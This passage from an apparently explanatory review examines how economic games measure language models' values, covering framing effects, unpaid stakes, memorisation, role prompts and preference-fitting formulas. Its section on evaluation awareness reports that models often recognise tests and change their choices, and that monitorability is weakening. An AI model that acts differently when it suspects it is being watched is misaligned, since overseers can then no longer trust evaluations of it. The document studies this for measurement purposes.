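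Models, like people, play the same game differently when the story around it changes. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when the story was about sharing between friends or about the environment than in other settings. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with one about business, though it reconstructs this figure from published results for three models. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) reports that Engel and colleagues (2025) also found that framing changes models' play in the prisoner's dilemma much as it changes people's.

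The same objection applies to some of Dong and colleagues' wordings. Their alternative versions of the trust game replace the anonymous participant with a business partner and the money with funds from the firm's account. In the ultimatum game, the stranger becomes a collaborator who helped earn the money. These details don't change the payoffs, but they affect what many people would consider fair. The alternatives all use the same kind of partner, so comparing them with each other is sounder than comparing them with the basic version, though a bonus and a research surplus may still call for different treatment.

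Whether the story, z, is irrelevant therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants its agent to respond only to money can treat every effect of the story as an error. But most values concern people's relationships, needs and past conduct as well as their payoffs, so a researcher studying a model's values can't treat every effect that way. The researcher can instead add who the recipient is and where the money came from to x, the inputs to the fitted rule, and test the rule on new wordings that keep the recipient and source the same. A model that gives 50% to friends and 20% to strangers, however the prompt describes them, would pass.

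A simpler check is to paraphrase the story. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), researchers gave models instructions ranging from prohibitive to permissive, each in its original wording, a formal one and a conversational one. The instructions' effect under the three wordings was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 in one task, and 0.034, 0.031 and 0.029 in another. The models were responding mainly to what the instructions meant.

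Cobben and colleagues' results are harder to classify. Their stories describe high-stakes dilemmas, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. In stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the self-interested outcome about 91% of the time. The models may still be consistent, because an arms race endangers millions of people who do not appear in a two-player payoff table.

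But Cobben and colleagues also kept the story and added the numbers. Across the prisoner's dilemma and the similar game of Chicken, models then reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often. The rate fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Repeated runs of the original stories varied by only about 1.6 points, so chance does not explain the fall. The endangered people were still in the story, so it is harder to defend the change as a response to a new situation. Perhaps the numbers led some models to treat the dilemma as an exercise in maximising a score.

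Suggestions raise a similar difficulty. Montero-Porras and colleagues gave models a prefilled number in games about using a shared resource and contributing to a common fund. Models often kept the number, even when no strategy would lead to it. If the prompt says that "the system suggests" the number, a model might reasonably take it as advice. Yet the same model could follow the number closely under one wording and ignore it under another that left it just as free to choose.

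Describing the same facts as gains or as losses is a clearer case. For example, a treatment that saves 80 out of 100 patients also loses 20. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that this kind of change altered the recommendations of seven models in 22% to 63% of cases, depending on the model (33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6). Rewriting the prompts in a conversational style did not change the average shift in how much risk the models recommended. People are also susceptible to this, but that similarity doesn't make the models any more consistent.

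### Which changes count against a stable value?

| What the researcher changes | What it changes about the situation | Does a shift in choices count against a stable value? |
|---|---|---|
| Order or labels of the options | Nothing, unless players must match each other's choices | Yes |
| Layout of the same instructions | Nothing | Yes |
| "BTC" or "Bitcoin" | Nothing | Yes |
| Gains or equivalent losses | Only the emphasis | Yes |
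| Free answer or menu | Which exact amounts are available | Yes, if the preferred amount is on the menu |
| Unrelated system prompt | The model's general role | Yes for a claim about the model in general, but not for a claim about one product |
| Size of the stakes | What giving costs and how much it helps | Not by itself |
| Stranger or business partner | The relationship between the players | No, if paraphrases of each version give the same result |
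| Persona | The character the model plays | No |

The table includes stakes because researchers sometimes treat them as a matter of presentation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and found that cooperation changed, but a player may have good reason to treat a thousand dollars differently from a cent. The effect also varied with the language of the prompt. This would be more troubling if the prompts were otherwise equivalent, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the players' objective differently from the others.

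A model's choices can also be stable because they don't change even when they should. A model that halved every sum, for example, would pass every test of wording in the table. In Saponara and colleagues' centipede games, most models played much the same way whether the prompt asked them to choose for themselves or to predict a participant's choice. They also played much the same way in both versions of the game, whereas people cooperated more in the version that could end with an equal split.

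## Does it matter that no money is paid and the model may know the game?

Even if a model gave the same amount under every wording, its situation would differ from that of a person playing the dictator game. A student who gives away $40 in a laboratory goes home with $40 less, but a model has no money to gain or lose. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the game, which the student has probably never read about. The student also knows that an experimenter is collecting the choices and plays as themselves, whereas the model may recognize the prompt as a test and may be answering as a character or on behalf of a user. Any of these differences could change the size of a gift even if the model and the student had the same values.

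### What a stake means to a player that keeps nothing

People are more generous with imaginary money. Forsythe and colleagues (1994) ran a $5 dictator game at the University of Iowa in which 45 participants played for real money and 46 did not. The unpaid group gave more. Giving costs nothing in an unpaid game, so it is weaker evidence of what someone would give up.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this experiment and eleven other classic studies for language models in *HumanStudy-Bench*. They kept the paid and unpaid groups but paid nothing in either, so for a model the two can differ only in their instructions. A model that gave more in the unpaid version would reproduce the human result but not its cause, because it had no real money to lose in either version. The benchmark's score for strategic games averages this comparison with others from four studies, so it doesn't show whether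 models reproduced the effect of payment.

A small change to a formula from an earlier section suggests how a player with no use for money would behave. In the account of norms in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, a dictator with $100 weighs the money kept against the discomfort of giving less than half. Let m be the value that the player puts on each dollar kept, which the original formula sets at 1:

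U = m(100 − c) − γ(50 − c)²

The best gift is then c = 50 − m/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. With γ = 0.02, a player who fully values the money (m = 1) gives $25, one who values it half as much gives $37.50, and one with no use for it (m = 0) gives $50. When m is zero, even the slightest wish to follow the norm produces an equal split. An equal split from a language model may therefore be very weak evidence of how much weight the model puts on fairness.

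An altruistic player who had no use for money and wanted the recipient to have as much as possible would give all $100. Most of the models Einwiller and colleagues tested usually gave half, which fits following a norm that requires no sacrifice better than it fits this kind of altruism.

A model may play the part of someone who wants the money. DeepSeek-R1 kept everything in almost all of its dictator games, although it had no more use for the money than GPT-4o did. If the model is playing a part, the stake is a detail in a story, and the gift reflects the model's prediction of what such a character would do. A larger stated sum changes the story, but the model still gives up no real money.

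A stake can also be real for someone else, as when a company's agent gives away a client's money. A researcher could promise to pass the model's gift to a charity, and do so. Alexander and Kling point out that consequentiality assumes a respondent with something at stake, so only an experiment can show whether a model answers differently when someone will act on its answer.

To test whether having something to lose changes the model's choices, a researcher could let it divide something it needs for a task. Suppose it is answering questions for a user and has 100 database searches, some of which it can pass to an agent working for someone else. In one version it needs nearly all of them to finish the job, and in the other it needs ten and the rest will expire. A model that passes on 50 in both versions is probably just halving the number, whereas one that keeps more when it needs more is responding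 to what it would give up.

A second comparison would check for imitation. The model would play a paid and an unpaid dictator game and, in separate conversations, predict what students would give in each. If payment changes the model's own gifts by as much as it changes its predictions, the model may be reproducing what it has learned about people.

### Games that the model has read about

Models can recall what they have read about the standard games, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it wrote that ultimatum proposers commonly offer 30–40%. Researchers make recall easier when they reuse published instructions, as Einwiller and colleagues did before writing their own variations. Recall could make a model's choice more selfish or more generous, because the literature contains both the self-interested solution and the more generous amounts that people actually choose.

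Liu and colleagues tested whether memory explains how closely models match people. Their measure of agreement starts from p, the probability that an effect exists given the human data, and q, the same probability given the model's data:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the human data make an effect 99% likely and the model's data make it 30% likely, agreement is about 0.30. The full version also scores a model near zero if it shows the opposite effect.

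Researchers rewrote the materials of two studies, once in new words and once with generic descriptions in place of names. One study was the trust game. The other asked people whether a company chairman had intentionally caused a side effect of a business decision, and far more said yes when the side effect was harmful. Across four models, rewriting lowered average agreement from 0.97 to 0.92 for the chairman story. For the trust game, agreement fell from 0.35 to 0.32 with new words and hardly changed with generic descriptions. After the task, the researchers also asked the models to name the source.

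| Model | Study | Runs that correctly named the source | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Chairman story | 100% | 0.998 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Chairman story | 5% | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Trust game | 95% | 0.293 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Trust game | 65% | 0.353 |

GPT-OSS-120b matched people on the chairman story despite rarely recognising it, and both models usually recognised the trust game but failed to match people on it. Recognising a study is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its results. But memory could still affect a model's choices. For example, a model that recognises the trust game might play the textbook solution, which would make it less like people. The rewritten versions also kept the quantities and structure, so a model could still identify a trust game from the tripled transfer.

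A stronger precaution is to invent games. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) starts from a published game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. In the original experiment, 62% of people asked for 17 or 18 and 12% asked for 19. GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 games, so it was not reproducing the published distribution. When Manning and Horton changed the range to 1–10 and the shekels to points, its choices tended to cluster at 9. GPT-4o seems to have carried over the rule "one below the maximum" rather than a remembered number.

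They defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range, the bonus and the rules for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random and collected usable choices from 4,249 people. Because the games were sampled at random, the average result holds for the whole family, even if a few of the games already exist in print. Without extra instructions, GPT-4o assigned about a fifth less probability to people's actual choices than a uniform guess across the options would. With a mixture of instructions about how many steps ahead to reason, it assigned 22% more than a uniform guess.

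These are mostly tests of strategic reasoning, but Manning and Horton also wrote eight new games about social preferences. In one, a player can take $1.00 and give two others $0.75 each, or take $0.50 and give them $1.00 each. The share of GPT-4o's answers choosing each option differed from the human share by an average of 26 percentage points in the eight new games and 42 points in six published dictator games. If GPT-4o were repeating memorised answers, it should have matched humans more closely on the published games, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

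In both sets, GPT-4o mostly chose the option listed second. In the examples that Manning and Horton print, that option is also the more generous one, so its choices may reflect generosity or a preference for the second position.

Changing the payoffs rules out a remembered answer to that exact question, but not a general lesson, absorbed from many papers, that decent players share. A researcher could test for this by having the model play either the standard dictator game or a newly invented equivalent, and starting half of the conversations for each game with the usual human results for the dictator game. If seeing those results changes how much the model gives in the new game but not in the standard one, the model was probably already drawing on them in the standard game. If it changes giving in neither game, knowing the results probably has little influence.

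### Suspicion of a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model may mention a test in its reasoning, or its awareness may be visible only in its activations. Such awareness may become harder to detect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

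Recent models often seem to suspect they are being tested and to act on that suspicion. In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had influenced the model's behaviour. The scores indicated that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

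These figures come from alignment tests and do not show that awareness changes play in economic games, though there are reasons to expect that it might. A request to divide $100 with an anonymous partner and put the answer in double brackets looks much more like a test than like ordinary work. People give more when an experimenter can see their choices. A model that suspects a test of character may also give more, but one that suspects a test of reasoning may look for the self-interested solution and give nothing. The effect could differ between models, or between two prompts for the same model.

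To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes how much it gives, the researcher has to vary that awareness. Comparing conversations in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't is not enough, because whatever raised the suspicion, such as an unusually detailed chain of reasoning, might also have changed the gift.

The effect of being tested is harder to separate from the effect of having no real stakes in models than in people. Human participants know that they are in an experiment, but they also know that the money is real. A model that suspects a test may conclude both that someone is judging its answer and that the answer has no real consequences. To separate the two effects, a researcher could use four versions of the same game, varying whether the prompt mentions an evaluation and whether it states that a real recipient will receive the gift. The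 researcher would also need to check whether the model believed these statements, since it may take an assurance that the payment is real as further evidence of a test.

Another option is to hide the game in ordinary work. The model might have to divide an unspent training budget between its own team and another while processing a company's accounts. If it gives much more in the undisguised game, with the same sums and equally needy recipients, a plausible explanation is that it suspected a test.

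### Whose choice is it?

Human players in a dictator game know without being told that the choice is their own. Researchers may prompt a model to choose for itself, to play an imagined person or to act for a user, and many prompts leave the role unspecified.

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of setting the model's role. The first gave the model no identity, the second told it that it was a human participant in a psychology experiment, the third added details such as age and education, and the fourth added a life story. Telling the model only that it was human did not significantly change its average agreement with people. The personal details raised agreement for nine of ten models.

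Adding life stories to the personal details did not improve agreement further on average. In the four strategic studies, which include the dictator and trust games, it lowered agreement for nine of the ten models and made no difference for the tenth. The stories may themselves have conveyed values. One describes a landscape architect whose neighbours know him as reliable and generous, which comes close to telling the model how to play.

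People have different expectations of a model that acts for a user. In the first of two experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 1,153 people in the UK rated every way of splitting £10 in a dictator game. For half of them the dictator was a person, and for the rest it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus for giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others consider appropriate.

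People rated an equal split as the most appropriate whether a person or the model chose it. But they rated the model's decision as less appropriate than a person's for the eight of eleven splits that gave the recipient £7 or less. Even for an equal split, they rated the model's decision 0.196 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, a little under a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. The difference was larger for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient.

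In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject a person's offer than for another person to do so. They considered it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but only when the offer was more than half of the money. For low offers, the difference was not significant.

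These are judgements of social appropriateness, which may not match what the user would want. Someone who delegates a negotiation may prefer an agent that keeps more than half. A model that learned to do what the public approves of would split equally whether it was acting for itself or for a user, so an equal split does not show which role it has taken on.

A researcher can test which role a model adopts by default by asking the same question with each role named in the prompt, and again with no role named. Suppose that a model gives $50 when it chooses for itself, predicts that a typical person would give $28, and gives $10 when it acts for a user. If it gives about $28 when the prompt names no role, it is probably imitating people. The version with a user should also state what the user wants. Otherwise, a gift of $10 could mean either that the model puts the user's interests first or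 that it assumes the user is selfish.

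## Can values be separated from beliefs and mistakes in a model's choices?

A model that offers half of $100 in the ultimatum game may dislike inequality, or it may want the money and expect the responder to refuse anything less. It may also have misunderstood the rules. Economists try to separate these explanations by writing a formula for what a player values, adding assumptions about its beliefs and how often it makes mistakes, and finding the combination that best fits many choices. This works only if the experiment includes situations where the explanations predict different choices.

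### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that several puzzling experimental results make sense if some people care about equity. With two players, their formula for a player's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The coefficient α measures how much the player dislikes each dollar of disadvantage, and β how much the player dislikes each dollar of advantage. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

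A dictator who gives away s dollars out of $100, up to half, keeps 100 − s and ends up ahead by 100 − 2s. The dictator's utility is therefore

U = 100 − s − β(100 − 2s) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

If β is above 0.5, utility rises with every dollar given until the split is equal. Giving more than half would cost money and put the dictator behind, so the best gift is $50. If β is below 0.5, the best gift is nothing. The formula can explain a gift of $30 only if β is exactly 0.5, which makes every gift up to $50 equally good, or if the player makes mistakes.

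A responder who accepts an offer of s, where s is below $50, ends up behind by 100 − 2s. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and a utility of zero, so the responder accepts if

s − α(100 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ 100α / (1 + 2α)

The lowest acceptable offer is $25 with α = 0.5 and $40 with α = 2. Converting an estimate of α into the choice it implies can expose errors. For example, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an α of about 0.454 for Google's Gemma, which implies that the model refuses offers below about 24% of the money. But the same study describes Gemma as accepting any positive offer.

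A selfish proposer who expects the responder to refuse anything below half of the $100 also offers $50. This can still be the best offer when the proposer is unsure whether the responder would refuse less. If the responder's minimum is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50, an offer of s in that range succeeds with probability s/50 and earns (100 − s) × s/50 on average. An offer of $40 earns $48 on average, and an offer of $50 earns $50, the most the proposer can expect.

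| Player | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, expects the responder to accept any positive offer | $0 | $1 |
| Selfish, expects the responder to refuse less than half | $0 | $50 |
| β above 0.5 | $50 | $50 |

The dictator game tells the last two players apart, as long as they understand it. Researchers can also try to measure beliefs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) asks models both what they would do and what they expect the other player to do. A stated belief may not be the one that guides a choice, so *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares role-playing models' statements with their behaviour in a repeated trust game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* infers beliefs by feeding a model's answers back to it until they stabilise. The inferred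 expectations about other players' trustworthiness helped predict how the models played the trust game.

### Estimates from the dictator game

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated the Fehr-Schmidt coefficients for open-weight models. In their version of the dictator game, the dictator keeps the whole sum if the recipient refuses the offer, so a selfish dictator has no reason to fear a refusal. Most of the ten models still tended to offer about half as dictator, and the size of the sum made almost no difference. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, which made its coefficients impossible to estimate.

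In the notation above, β was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the other nine models, and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little. The estimates of α ranged from about 1.1 to 3.3. Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which both coefficients are between 0.4 and 0.5 for people, and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

The exact values of these coefficients mean little, though. Cook and colleagues add random noise of size λ to the utility of each offer, which allows for variation in a model's answers. When the sum is fixed, every dollar given up to half costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the experiment never varies the dictator's payoff and the inequality separately. As a result, the predicted offers depend only on two ratios:

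(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

The first ratio determines how quickly offers become rarer as they fall further below half, and the second how quickly they become rarer as they rise further above it. These two ratios are not enough to determine α, β and the noise separately. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the estimates are β = 1.5 and α = 1.8, but β = 0.75 and α = 0.08 would predict the same offers if the noise were a quarter as large. A responder with α = 1.8 would refuse offers below about $39 out of $100, while one with α = 0.08 would refuse only those below about $7.

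If the formula is right, the offers show whether β is above or below 0.5. It is above 0.5 for most of these models, while the human average is below. This supports the conclusion that the models dislike being ahead more than the average person does, but it doesn't support the comparison for being behind. Values of β above 1, such as 1.5, would also be strange, because a player who was ahead would be happier after burning a dollar of their own. Narrowing the gap would matter more to them than losing the dollar. The dictator game doesn't offer that option.

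The formula also does not account for a player who misunderstands the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by writing that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, although it would have kept everything if the recipient had refused. A selfish model that confused this game with the ultimatum game could offer half and get a high estimate of β. Answers can also depend on the role in the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1% when it advised the dictator but gave about 44% when the same description asked it to be the dictator, and no single β fits both answers.

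Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the Fehr-Schmidt formula is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour in their game. They also gave the models a task in which some choices are clearly mistakes. A worker who receives a daily unemployment benefit is offered a series of permanent jobs and can accept or reject each one. Accepting a wage below the benefit is a mistake however impatient the worker is, yet nearly all the models sometimes did it. When a model's choices were consistent enough to analyse, its estimated discount factor (the value today of a dollar received tomorrow) usually averaged between 20 and 80 cents. Estimates for the same model and prompt also varied widely. Such extreme impatience may reflect trouble with the calculation rather than a preference for money now.

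It is sensible to check that a model's choices are consistent before estimating its preferences. If the choices contradict one another, a formula fitted to them may give precise coefficients for preferences that the model does not have. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests whether choices involving risk follow basic rules of consistency before estimating risk aversion.

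### Estimating values and mistakes together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) built the Preference-Behavior Model, a more complete account of a language model's choices. They applied it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games against a scripted partner. Each game lasts one to five rounds, and in every round both players receive ten tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10.

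The first game is a public goods game. The second is a collective-risk dilemma, in which players may lose part of the money they keep if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. The third is a common-pool resource dilemma, in which players draw on a shared stock that can run out. The games also produce an environmental score, which appears in the prompt separately from the players' earnings.

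Abels and colleagues deal with beliefs by telling the model in the prompt exactly how its partner will behave, for example that the partner will copy the model's previous choice. The model does not have to guess, but this means the study cannot show how these models behave with a partner whose intentions they don't know.

The formula for what a model values is

U = (1/10) × {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE}

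where X is the model's total payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weight m is for money, q for equality and e for the environment, and m + |q| + e = 1. A negative q means that the model prefers inequality. The altruism share a divides the weight on money between the two players. At a = 0, the model cares only about its own money, at a = 1 only about the partner's, and at a = 0.5 about the total, whoever receives it. Unlike the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this one can describe a dictator who gives everything away.

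The estimated weights must add up to 1, so they describe relative priorities. Abels and colleagues also varied the players' starting money, their returns and the environmental consequences across 500 scenarios per game. In some scenarios, a contribution helps the partner but harms the environment. These conflicts provide information that dividing a fixed sum does not.

Five more parameters describe how a model turns its values into choices:

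| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | How reliably the model chooses the actions that the formula rates most highly |
| Discount factor | How much later rounds count compared with the current one |
| One-step planning | How often the model ignores later rounds altogether |
| Repetition bias | How strongly the model tends to repeat or avoid its previous choice |
| Lapse rate | How often the model chooses at random |

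Apart from repetition bias and lapses, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(precision × value), so precision works like the inverse of the temperature setting. At a precision of 20, a wholly selfish model is about 7.4 times as likely to choose an action as one that earns it one token less. With a lapse rate of 0.11, each of the eleven actions would have a probability of at least 1%.

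A researcher who ignores planning can mistake a selfish model for an altruist. Suppose that in a two-round public goods game, each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.9 to the other player, and the partner copies the model's previous choice. For each token the model contributes in the first round, it loses 0.4 in that round but gains 0.9 in the second, because the partner contributes one more token. A selfish model that plans ahead therefore contributes all ten tokens in the first round, while one that considers only the current round contributes none.

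In the last round there are no later rounds to plan for, so a selfish model contributes nothing. If equality and the environment carry no weight, a model contributes when 0.9a > 0.4(1 − a), that is, when a is above about 0.31. The last round is therefore a much cleaner test of concern for the partner.

### Generous in one kind of task, selfish in another

Abels and colleagues compared the games with fifteen elicitation tasks, ten taken from earlier research and five they designed. One environmental task counts as three because it uses three different causes. The tasks include the social value orientation test, simple two-option dictator games and choices between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental organisation. A full set contains 220 menus of options. Every choice affects the same three outcomes as in the games, so the same formula applies to both.

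Without a persona, the models' results differed greatly between the elicitation tasks and the games. In the elicitation tasks, all three models put roughly equal weight on their own money and the other person's, so a was close to 0.5, but in all three games it was close to zero. The models also gave the environment a high weight in the elicitation tasks and a much lower one in the games. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both, whereas Cook and colleagues found strong inequality aversion in other models. This difference may arise partly because their formula has no term for direct concern for the recipient, so any generosity is counted as a dislike of inequality.

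Poor planning cannot fully explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the values estimated from the elicitation tasks to predict choices in the last round, and the models earned more for themselves than predicted in every game. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more than predicted and left their partner with much less.

This is poor convergent validity for tasks meant to measure the same preferences, but the two settings differ in ways that might matter to a player with stable values. The recipient in an elicitation task only receives money, whereas the partner in a game also makes choices and follows a rule stated in the prompt. The environmental outcome in the elicitation tasks is a contribution to an organisation or the cancellation of emission permits, while in the games it is a number of abstract units. A model could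 value the contribution or the cancelled permits more than the abstract units without being inconsistent.

### Values written into the prompt

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 persona profiles. One persona cares only about its own money, another only about other people's, and others combine money, equality or inequality, and the environment. One has no preferences, so the researchers left it out when they compared the estimates with the intended values.

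| Setting | Correlation between intended and estimated values |
|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 |
| Elicitation tasks | 0.83 |

These correlations are high partly because many of the intended values are extreme. The average estimate of a in the games was 0.05 when the persona cared only about its own money and 0.93 when it cared only about the other player's. Finer differences were harder to recover. Intended weights on money of one third and one half produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

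The full model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a perfect planner with the intended values, and better than a version that kept the intended values but estimated the five behavioural parameters. Both the values and the mistakes therefore help explain the choices.

A model fitted in one game could also predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues kept all of its parameters, recalculated what each action was worth under the new rules, and usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the perfect planner did. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's choices in the common-pool resource dilemma, and of Muse's choices in the public goods game when the model had been fitted in the common-pool resource dilemma. Predictions were best when the model had been fitted in the collective-risk dilemma.

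This is weaker evidence of lasting values than it may seem, because the tests of prediction across games used personas, so both prompts contained the same description of what to value. The researchers also transferred the behavioural parameters along with the values, and either could have made the predictions accurate. When the models had no persona, *a* was near zero in all three games, which is better evidence about their default values. But each game was described in only one way, so wording shared by all three descriptions could have produced that agreement.

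### A personality that changes offers but not responses

A prompt can also change a model's choices in one role and leave them almost unchanged in another. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models personalities with five levels of the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to put one's own interests first even when this harms others. In an ultimatum game with €40, proposers chose between splitting the money equally and keeping €32, and responders decided whether to accept €8.

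As the prompted personality became more selfish, the share of equal offers fell from 91% to 17%. Acceptance averaged 80%, rising from 69% at the least selfish level to 92% in the middle, then falling to 75% at the most selfish. The level of selfishness accounted for 37% of the variation in offers but only 4% of the variation in responses. Yet the responders' explanations changed as much as the proposers' did, mentioning fairness less and gain more. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed the models' language without changing their motives.

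The uneven pattern of acceptance could also come from models following their instructions. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, any responder with α below one third accepts the offer of 20% of the money, so even a large change in values below that point doesn't affect the choice. The personality descriptions also give opposite characters reasons to accept. The least selfish character rarely harms others, and refusing would cost the proposer €32. A purely selfish character accepts because €8 is better than nothing. But at the most selfish level, the description adds that the character may enjoy other people's suffering, which is a reason to refuse.

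Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the descriptions for five of the models, telling the fair-minded character to punish greed and the selfish one to take the money. The correlation between selfishness and accepting offers then rose from −0.29 to 0.46. Because the new prompts almost stated the answer, this result shows that responders can follow a described personality, but not that they adopted its values.

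Offers also depend on beliefs. A selfish proposer should try to keep €32 only if the chance of acceptance is above 20/32, or 62.5%. Some of the equal offers at the most selfish level may therefore result from the expected risk of refusal. To check, the researchers would have to ask proposers to estimate the chance of refusal, or give them the same two options in a dictator game.

### Several values, a misread value or the wrong formula?

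The gap between elicitation tasks and games has at least three possible explanations. The first is that a model has several values that apply in different situations. A person may give generously to charity and still bargain hard over a used car, and we wouldn't call the difference a measurement error. Similarly, a model might care about someone who can only receive money but not about an opponent. The estimates of altruism from the task and the game would then both be correct, but neither would describe the model's altruism in general.

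A second explanation is that the model has one value and the researchers misread it in one of the settings, perhaps because the model misjudged the consequences of its choices. The persona results count against such a misjudgment. Models told to care only about the other player played accordingly, so they could usually work out which choices would help that player. But when no persona was present, they may still have taken the game as a request to earn as many tokens as possible. Their choices would then reflect a belief about the task and be weak evidence of what they value.

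The third possibility is that the formula is wrong. Abels and colleagues' formula depends only on final outcomes, so it has no term for rewarding a partner's kindness. It also cannot represent a rule such as "share when asked to divide money, and earn when asked to play a game".

Fitting more complicated formulas may not separate a model's values from its mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that behaviour does not reveal an agent's preferences without assumptions about how the agent makes mistakes, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the need for those assumptions. For example, a model that always splits money equally might value equality and choose well, or it might hate equality and always choose the worst option by its own values, and both accounts fit every choice it makes. Abels and colleagues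 likewise say that their method does not uniquely separate values from decision-making.

Researchers can still narrow the possibilities by presenting the same outcomes in two forms. In the last round of the public goods game described above, if the partner contributes five tokens and the model contributes nothing, the model earns 14.5 tokens and the partner earns 8. If the model contributes everything instead, it earns 10.5 and the partner earns 17. A researcher could list these two outcomes and the nine in between as ways to divide tokens with a passive recipient, and ask the model to choose one.

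A model that picks a generous division from the list but contributes nothing in the game is responding to something other than the payoffs, so no formula based on payoffs alone can fit both choices. The researcher could then add the game's features to the list one at a time, starting with a partner who also makes a choice, to find which one makes the model less generous. If the model is selfish in both the list and the game, the gap between the elicitation tasks and the games must come from their other differences, such as the range of payoffs they offer.

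## Do choices in games predict what a model does elsewhere?

A model's choices in games would be useful if they predicted its behaviour in other settings, even if nobody could say which values lie behind them. Hardly any studies have tested whether they do. The most direct test found links between choices in games and teamwork, but the links point in different directions and have little to do with values. Studies of other kinds of choice suggest that a model's preferences predict its advice much better than they predict its work, and questionnaires are even worse predictors.

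### What a fair test requires

To test criterion validity, a researcher obtains a model's game score and then measures a separate behaviour, named in advance, that the value being tested should affect. If that value is altruism, the behaviour might be how much of its computing budget an agent gives up to help another user's agent. Skill at mathematics would not be suitable, even if it correlated with giving in the game.

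The game also has to predict better than things that are easier to find out, such as how capable the model is. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Capability could therefore produce a correlation between two behaviours that have nothing else in common. The standard correction is the partial correlation between a game score g and a behaviour b, holding capability c constant:

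partial correlation = (r_gb − r_gc × r_bc) / √[(1 − r_gc²)(1 − r_bc²)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that gifts in a game correlate with helpful behaviour elsewhere at 0.36, and that both correlate with capability at 0.6. The partial correlation between gifts and helpful behaviour, controlling for capability, is then zero, because its numerator is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6. Knowing a model's gifts would not improve a prediction of its helpful behaviour that already used its capability.

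The developer's name is an even simpler predictor. Cobben and colleagues found that Anthropic's models reached the best joint outcomes on average in their high-stakes dilemmas, followed by Meta's and then OpenAI's, with no clear relation to capability. If developers also differ in how their models behave at work, a game score might add no information beyond who made the model.

Finally, the scores have to vary between models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. If every model contributes nothing, contributions cannot predict which model will be more helpful.

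### A direct test with 41 models

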